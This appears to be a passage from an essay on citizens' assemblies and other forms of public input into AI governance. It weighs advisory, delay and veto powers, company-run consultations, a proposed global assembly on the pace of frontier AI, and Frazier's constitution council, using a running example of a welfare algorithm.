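In a blog post from August 2026, Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance:

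1. **Setting values.** An assembly considers what society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept in return. This is a moral question, and there is usually time to discuss it.
2. **Diagnosing an incident.** Specialists find out what went wrong. The work is urgent and technical, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous.
3. **Responding to an emergency.** Officials act quickly, within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.
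4. **Reviewing institutional conduct.** An assembly judges afterwards whether officials and institutions acted legitimately.

Rose (2026) proposes a simpler division in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts implement them. Rose works at IBM and previously worked at Meta, and both companies would be subject to whatever the public decided. Xiyue's version is more useful because it gives the public a role after a system is in use. It also fits the evidence from juries and NICE fairly well, since both show lay people making moral judgements that differ from those of professionals. But nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement, and facts and values are harder to separate than either proposal suggests.

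Suppose the welfare office updates its model, and wrongful investigations fall from 800 to 700. Among single parents they rise from 200 to 300, while among everyone else they fall from 600 to 400. An engineer who monitors the total will report an improvement, but one who compares the two groups will report a fault. Someone therefore has to decide whether single parents are a group worth comparing before anyone can say whether there is an incident to diagnose. If specialists make that decision alone, the assembly may never hear about the increase among single parents.

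Collecting the facts can itself put people at risk. In the earlier example of a random check on 500 unflagged applicants, the city investigated 494 people with sound applications to get a fairly imprecise estimate of the errors it had missed. A statistician can calculate how much more precise the estimate would be with 1,000 people, but whether the extra precision justifies another 500 investigations is a value judgment.

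Values depend on facts too. A panel might think that a missed error is five times as bad as a wrongful investigation, but change its mind after learning that most missed errors are overpayments of €20. It might also refuse to choose between two thresholds once an engineer mentions that a phone call to each applicant would prevent half of the wrongful investigations. Members who set their values at the start and then went home would have judged without knowing how small the overpayments were or that phone calls were an option.

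The two groups therefore need to exchange information more than once. A panel could first list the harms and groups it wants the city to count. Experts would add any the panel had missed, explain what each measurement would cost, and report the results. The panel would then choose a threshold, and the experts would monitor the agreed measures and look for problems nobody had listed. This takes longer than Rose's division of labour, but it gives the public some influence over what counts as a fault.

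Emergency limits need the same attention. A rule that stops the system when rejections double would not be triggered by the update that harmed single parents, because the total number of investigations might hardly change. An assembly could add a limit for each group, but it cannot foresee every failure, so officials also need some freedom to stop a system for reasons the assembly did not list. A later review should judge officials by what they knew when they acted, since a sensible shutdown may turn out to have been unnecessary.

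A lay panel most needs a regulator for the last of Xiyue's tasks. An institution under review usually holds the records of its own conduct, and it can cite security or privacy, sometimes legitimately, as a reason to withhold them. A regulator with the power to inspect the originals could check whether that reason is valid and whether any summary given to the panel is complete. The panel would then judge whether the institution had behaved acceptably.

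## When does a lay panel's finding bind anyone?

An American judge has to accept a jury's acquittal, even if the judge would have convicted. Few lay panels outside the courts have this power. Most of those that have considered AI could only make recommendations, and officials or companies decided what to do with them. When a decision-maker can ignore a panel's finding without giving a reason or losing anything, the process is consultation, however carefully the panel studied the evidence.

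Consultation can still improve a system. Amsterdam's data scientists dropped age from Smart Check after the Participation Council objected to it. But the city chose which objections to act on, and it overrode the council's advice to stop the project. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for a "right to AI", proposals for governing AI typically give civic actors only "peripheral or transactional roles".

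### Advice, reply, delay and veto

Suppose the welfare office wants to move from the high threshold to the low one, and a citizens' jury votes against the change. What happens next depends on how much power the jury has:

| Power | What the city must do |
|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing. It can file the report and lower the threshold. |
| Duty to respond | Explain in public why finding 80 more errors justifies 520 more wrongful investigations. |
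| Power to delay | Keep the high threshold for a fixed period, such as three months. |
| Veto | Keep the high threshold unless the jury changes its mind. |

A duty to respond is stronger than advice. The city can still reject the finding, but it has to give a public reason, which journalists, courts and voters can then challenge. The duty has to be specific, because otherwise the city could reply without giving a reason, for example by thanking the jury and promising to consider its views.

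If the 10,000 applications arrive evenly over a year, a three-month delay spares about 130 people a wrongful investigation and leaves about 20 errors undetected. It also gives elected councillors time to read the jury's reasons before the change takes effect.

Whether a panel should have a veto depends partly on how often it is right. Suppose a panel reviews ten systems, two of which have serious faults. If its 25 members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. On average, the panel will then block 1.7 faulty systems and 1.2 sound ones. If the members vote in five blocs, accuracy falls to 68%, and the panel will block about 1.4 faulty systems and 2.6 sound ones. If the city only had a duty to respond, it could answer each mistaken objection with a letter. Since nobody has measured how well panels find faults in real systems,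 it would be rash to give them a veto on technical grounds. A veto also keeps the existing process in place, which may be worse than the system the panel blocked.

This argument doesn't apply to the choice of β, because there may be no correct value. The question for that choice is whether 25 people have any right to make it for everyone else.

### Authority over people who were not there

The political theorist Hélène Landemore holds that a body chosen by lot can represent the public, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen and a large enough draw will resemble the population more closely than most parliaments do. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, citing older forms of participation such as Swiss open-air assemblies and Indian village meetings.

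The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who did not take part have no reason to defer to those who did. They did not choose the members and cannot remove them. They also haven't heard the arguments that changed the members' minds, so the problem gets worse as deliberation gets more effective. Suppose 60% of a city's residents and 60% of the jurors favour the low threshold at the start, but only 30% of the jurors do after five days of deliberation. On Landemore's view, the jury may now speak for what residents would think if they had spent the same five days on the question, while on Lafont's view it is overruling what most residents do think. Lafont would use panels to prompt public debate but would not let them settle the question.

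Jason Brennan, also a philosopher, rejects the equality that Landemore and Lafont assume. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people are entitled to competent decisions from those who have power over them, and he would give more weight to competent people. Suppose 25 jurors take a test on their briefing and ten pass. Seven of those ten want the low threshold, as do five of the 15 who failed. The high threshold wins by 13 to 12 if votes are equal, but the low threshold wins by 19 to 16 if everyone who passed has two votes.

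No experiment could settle whether people are entitled to an equal say, but evidence could inform the dispute. To compare Landemore's view with Lafont's, researchers could give one random sample of residents the jury's verdict with its reasons, a second sample the verdict alone, and a third neither. If the reasons persuade people, the jury was a fairly good guide to what residents would accept after hearing the arguments. If the verdict alone persuades them just as well, people are deferring to strangers, which Lafont objects to. If neither has any effect, the jury has a weak claim to speak for them. Researchers would also need to run several juries, because if juries drawn from the same public are equally likely to reach opposite verdicts, neither verdict really represents that public.

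To check Brennan's proposal, the organisers could teach the 15 jurors who failed the test until they passed, then repeat the vote. If the 15 then vote like the other ten, ignorance explained the difference, and teaching removed it without reducing anyone's influence. If they still prefer the high threshold, the extra votes would have gone to people with different values or interests, perhaps people who never expect a welfare investigation. Either way, extra votes are hard to justify on a small jury with time to learn. Brennan has a stronger case in national elections, where nobody can give every voter five days of teaching.

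Lafont's objection is strong against giving a jury a veto but much weaker against giving it a power to delay, because a delay lets people who were not on the jury hear its reasons and decide for themselves.

### Public input run by AI companies

Several AI companies have asked the public how their products should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input on technology, produced a constitution, a set of written principles that a company trains its model to follow. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes it as "co-written by a thousand representative Americans". Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's proposals. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that Anthropic then trained a model on the result, and that in some areas its outputs were less biased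 than those of a model trained on the company's own constitution.

The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making the model worse. But it did not commit Anthropic to doing so again. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the constitution with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but none from the millions of people who use Claude.

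OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. In its 2025 collective alignment work, OpenAI compared public views with its written rules for how its models should behave, and decided for itself which changes to make. Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 for online discussions of harassment on its virtual reality platform. It then held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants.

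In Anthropic's largest exercise, held over one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, compared with 3 points for a sample of 1,000. But a larger sample doesn't make up for leaving out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who avoid it because they object to it.

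In all these exercises, the company chose the subject and kept the final decision. The subjects were mostly how a product should behave or what people wanted from it, so participants had little chance to oppose its release. Companies have a commercial reason to follow such advice when it makes their products more popular. Their response would reveal more about the public's power if participants asked for something expensive, such as a six-month delay.

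### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore wants companies to consult far more people, and her August 2026 essay proposes three stages. First, AI systems would ask hundreds of millions of chatbot users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft statement within months. Next, people would correct the draft in live online discussions. Finally, over several years, citizens' assemblies in every country and then a global assembly could amend or replace it.

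The first stage is quick, but the companies would own both the platform and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore concedes that the participants might not be representative. Suppose 70% of a billion chatbot users support a principle, but only 40% of the other seven billion people do. The consultation would show 70% support, when the true figure is about 44%. The summaries could add further bias. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The later stages are meant to correct such errors, but they might never happen if governments and companies were satisfied with the draft.

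A consultation this large could also impress people without changing anything. In essays listed in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to acting on it. No court could enforce Landemore's global constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained weight over decades although many signatories violate it. Governments and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips, but only if the others agreed to exclude them.

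Patel and Wilson (2025) noted in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, which would begin with climate change. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that such an assembly consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful models.

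Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI companies, and the larger race between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so hunters leave only if they fear that someone else will.

An example with invented numbers shows how fragile this is. Suppose each of five companies gets 10 if they all slow down, 0 if it slows down while another races, and 4 if it races, whatever the others do. A company should then slow down only if it sees more than a 40% chance that all four others will. If it thinks each of them is 80% likely to slow down, independently, that chance is about 41%. At 75% each, the chance is 32%, and the company should race. An inspector whom everyone trusted could raise the 75% to 95%, which would raise the chance that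 all four slow down to 81%.

The companies therefore need someone every side trusts to verify what their rivals are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a company's competitors if the company engages them and they judge it against its own thresholds. They want an assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

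An assembly could hardly inspect a training run by itself, so it would have to rely on those evaluators or others like them. Its independence would achieve little unless it could choose the evaluators and tell them what to look for. It might also struggle to both represent humanity and reassure rival governments. Of 100 members drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. The US government would probably not accept that assembly as a neutral witness, but one with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese would no longer reflect the world's population.

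The argument also assumes that both governments would rather share a slowdown than win the race. If one of them would rather win, knowing that its rival had slowed down would only encourage it to speed up. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If he meant it, a trustworthy witness would not be enough, and someone would have to enforce the assembly's conclusions. Another difficulty is that citizens' assemblies have usually taken most of a year.

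### A council to choose AI constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would use the government's spending power to make companies listen. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, sketches a People's AI Constitution Council that would work like this:

1. A random but representative group of 100 Americans spends three months learning about AI, then serves for two years.
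2. AI companies and research organisations submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they collect 100,000 signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, checks the submissions for omissions and undue risks, and evaluates models trained under them.
4. The Council selects three constitutions. It doesn't write its own.
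5. Companies that want federal contracts must train their models to one of the three.
6. The three constitutions last for two years, but CAISI can call the Council back earlier to consider amendments if the technology outgrows them.

Of the proposals made in 2026, this one has the clearest means of enforcement, because a company that refuses loses the contracts. The strength of this pressure depends on the company. If federal contracts bring in 3% of a company's revenue, and it expects a constitution to cost it 5% of its other sales, it should give up the contracts. Frazier expects few companies to do so, and thinks large firms and charities would also come to prefer models that meet the standard. But a company could train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else, including the city that runs the invented welfare office.

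The Council's independence is more doubtful. Experts in government and industry would prepare its training materials, CAISI would vet them, and the companies could submit the constitutions they already use. If those were the most polished submissions, the Council might choose three of them and change nothing. Kornbluh notes that the government has renamed its testing centre twice, but it is still part of the Commerce Department. The department's political leaders could therefore influence which risks the Council hears about.

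Members would also need evidence that a model follows the constitution its company has adopted. CAISI's evaluations could supply this, provided the Council sees the results and can ask for further tests. Even if a model followed its constitution perfectly, the choices that matter most to an applicant might remain open, because general principles do not determine β. To influence thresholds, the Council would have to choose constitutions with worked examples.

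Frazier admits that the proposal's details may contain "fatal flaws", and the easiest to fix concern the Council's independence. As the proposal stands, members who disliked all the constitutions would still have to pick three. Congress could let the Council reject every submission and give it a budget for its own evaluators.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to bring the findings of many local panels into international negotiations. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a white paper he wrote with three colleagues. The white paper asks those in charge of global AI governance to create "docking points", where they would hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations around the world. Communities would hold their own assemblies, and funders would pay for these and for the organisations that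 connect them to the negotiations.

The white paper appeared on 6 July 2026, the first day of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). An accompanying case book describes over 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. These totals measure participation, but judging the participants' power would require knowing how many of the exercises changed a decision.

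Local groups would run their own assemblies, so no single company or ministry could easily control all the questions. The seed funding came from the university, the Swiss foreign ministry, and two organisations that work on AI and participation. Switzerland is also hosting the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, one of the events the campaign hopes to influence, so the assemblies will need other funding if they want to criticise the host.

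The main weakness is that the UN body the campaign wants to link to has little power. It was created as a space for governments and others to "deliberate on today's most pressing AI challenges", a phrase quoted in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, and that the co-chairs later published a summary of the discussions. A link to this body could give citizens a hearing and perhaps a reply, but it could not make a company open its records or a government withdraw a system.

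Progress is also slow. In September, according to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, organisers were still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The delay matters more for a decision about next month's model than for lasting questions, such as what people want AI to do. The white paper also mentions community audit, which could become useful much sooner if a local assembly persuaded its city to share the error counts for a welfare algorithm. The city, unlike the UN, could then change the algorithm's threshold.

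### When is a panel more than decoration?

A panel needs some control over its agenda, and NICE's Citizens Council had little because NICE set its questions. A standing body can at least return to a badly framed question after a five-day jury would have disbanded. In 2026, participants in a one-day meeting of 99 officials, professionals, academics and members of the public recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

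A lay panel also needs its own experts. Amsterdam's Participation Council heard about Smart Check from the team building it. A statistician working for the council could have suggested tests the team had not considered. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* lists three conditions for the public to challenge decisions about AI: access to alternative and independent information, the capability to organise, and a separation of powers.

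Those experts can't do much without access to records, though they may not need to see every file. The journalists who found Smart Check's bias against applicants with children saw only the totals from tests the city ran for them. A panel could learn a good deal without reading anyone's private records if it had the right to specify such tests and a regulator confirmed that the institution had run them properly.

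The institution should have to give a reasoned reply by a deadline and before it acts. NICE gave reasons for rejecting the Citizens Council's advice on rescue, but only after two years. If the Council had been able to answer within a month, it could have explained that it wanted a limited exception, not spending without regard to cost. NICE might still have rejected the advice, but it would have had to explain why even a limited exception was wrong.

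Finally, somebody has to check what the institution did afterwards. If the thousand Americans who contributed to Anthropic's experiment in 2023 had been entitled to meet again in January 2026, they could have compared the company's new constitution with their own and asked about each principle that was missing. The best time to arrange such a meeting is before the panel starts work, when the institution doesn't yet know whether the findings will embarrass it. At that point it could set the date, put the money aside, and give somebody else control of both.
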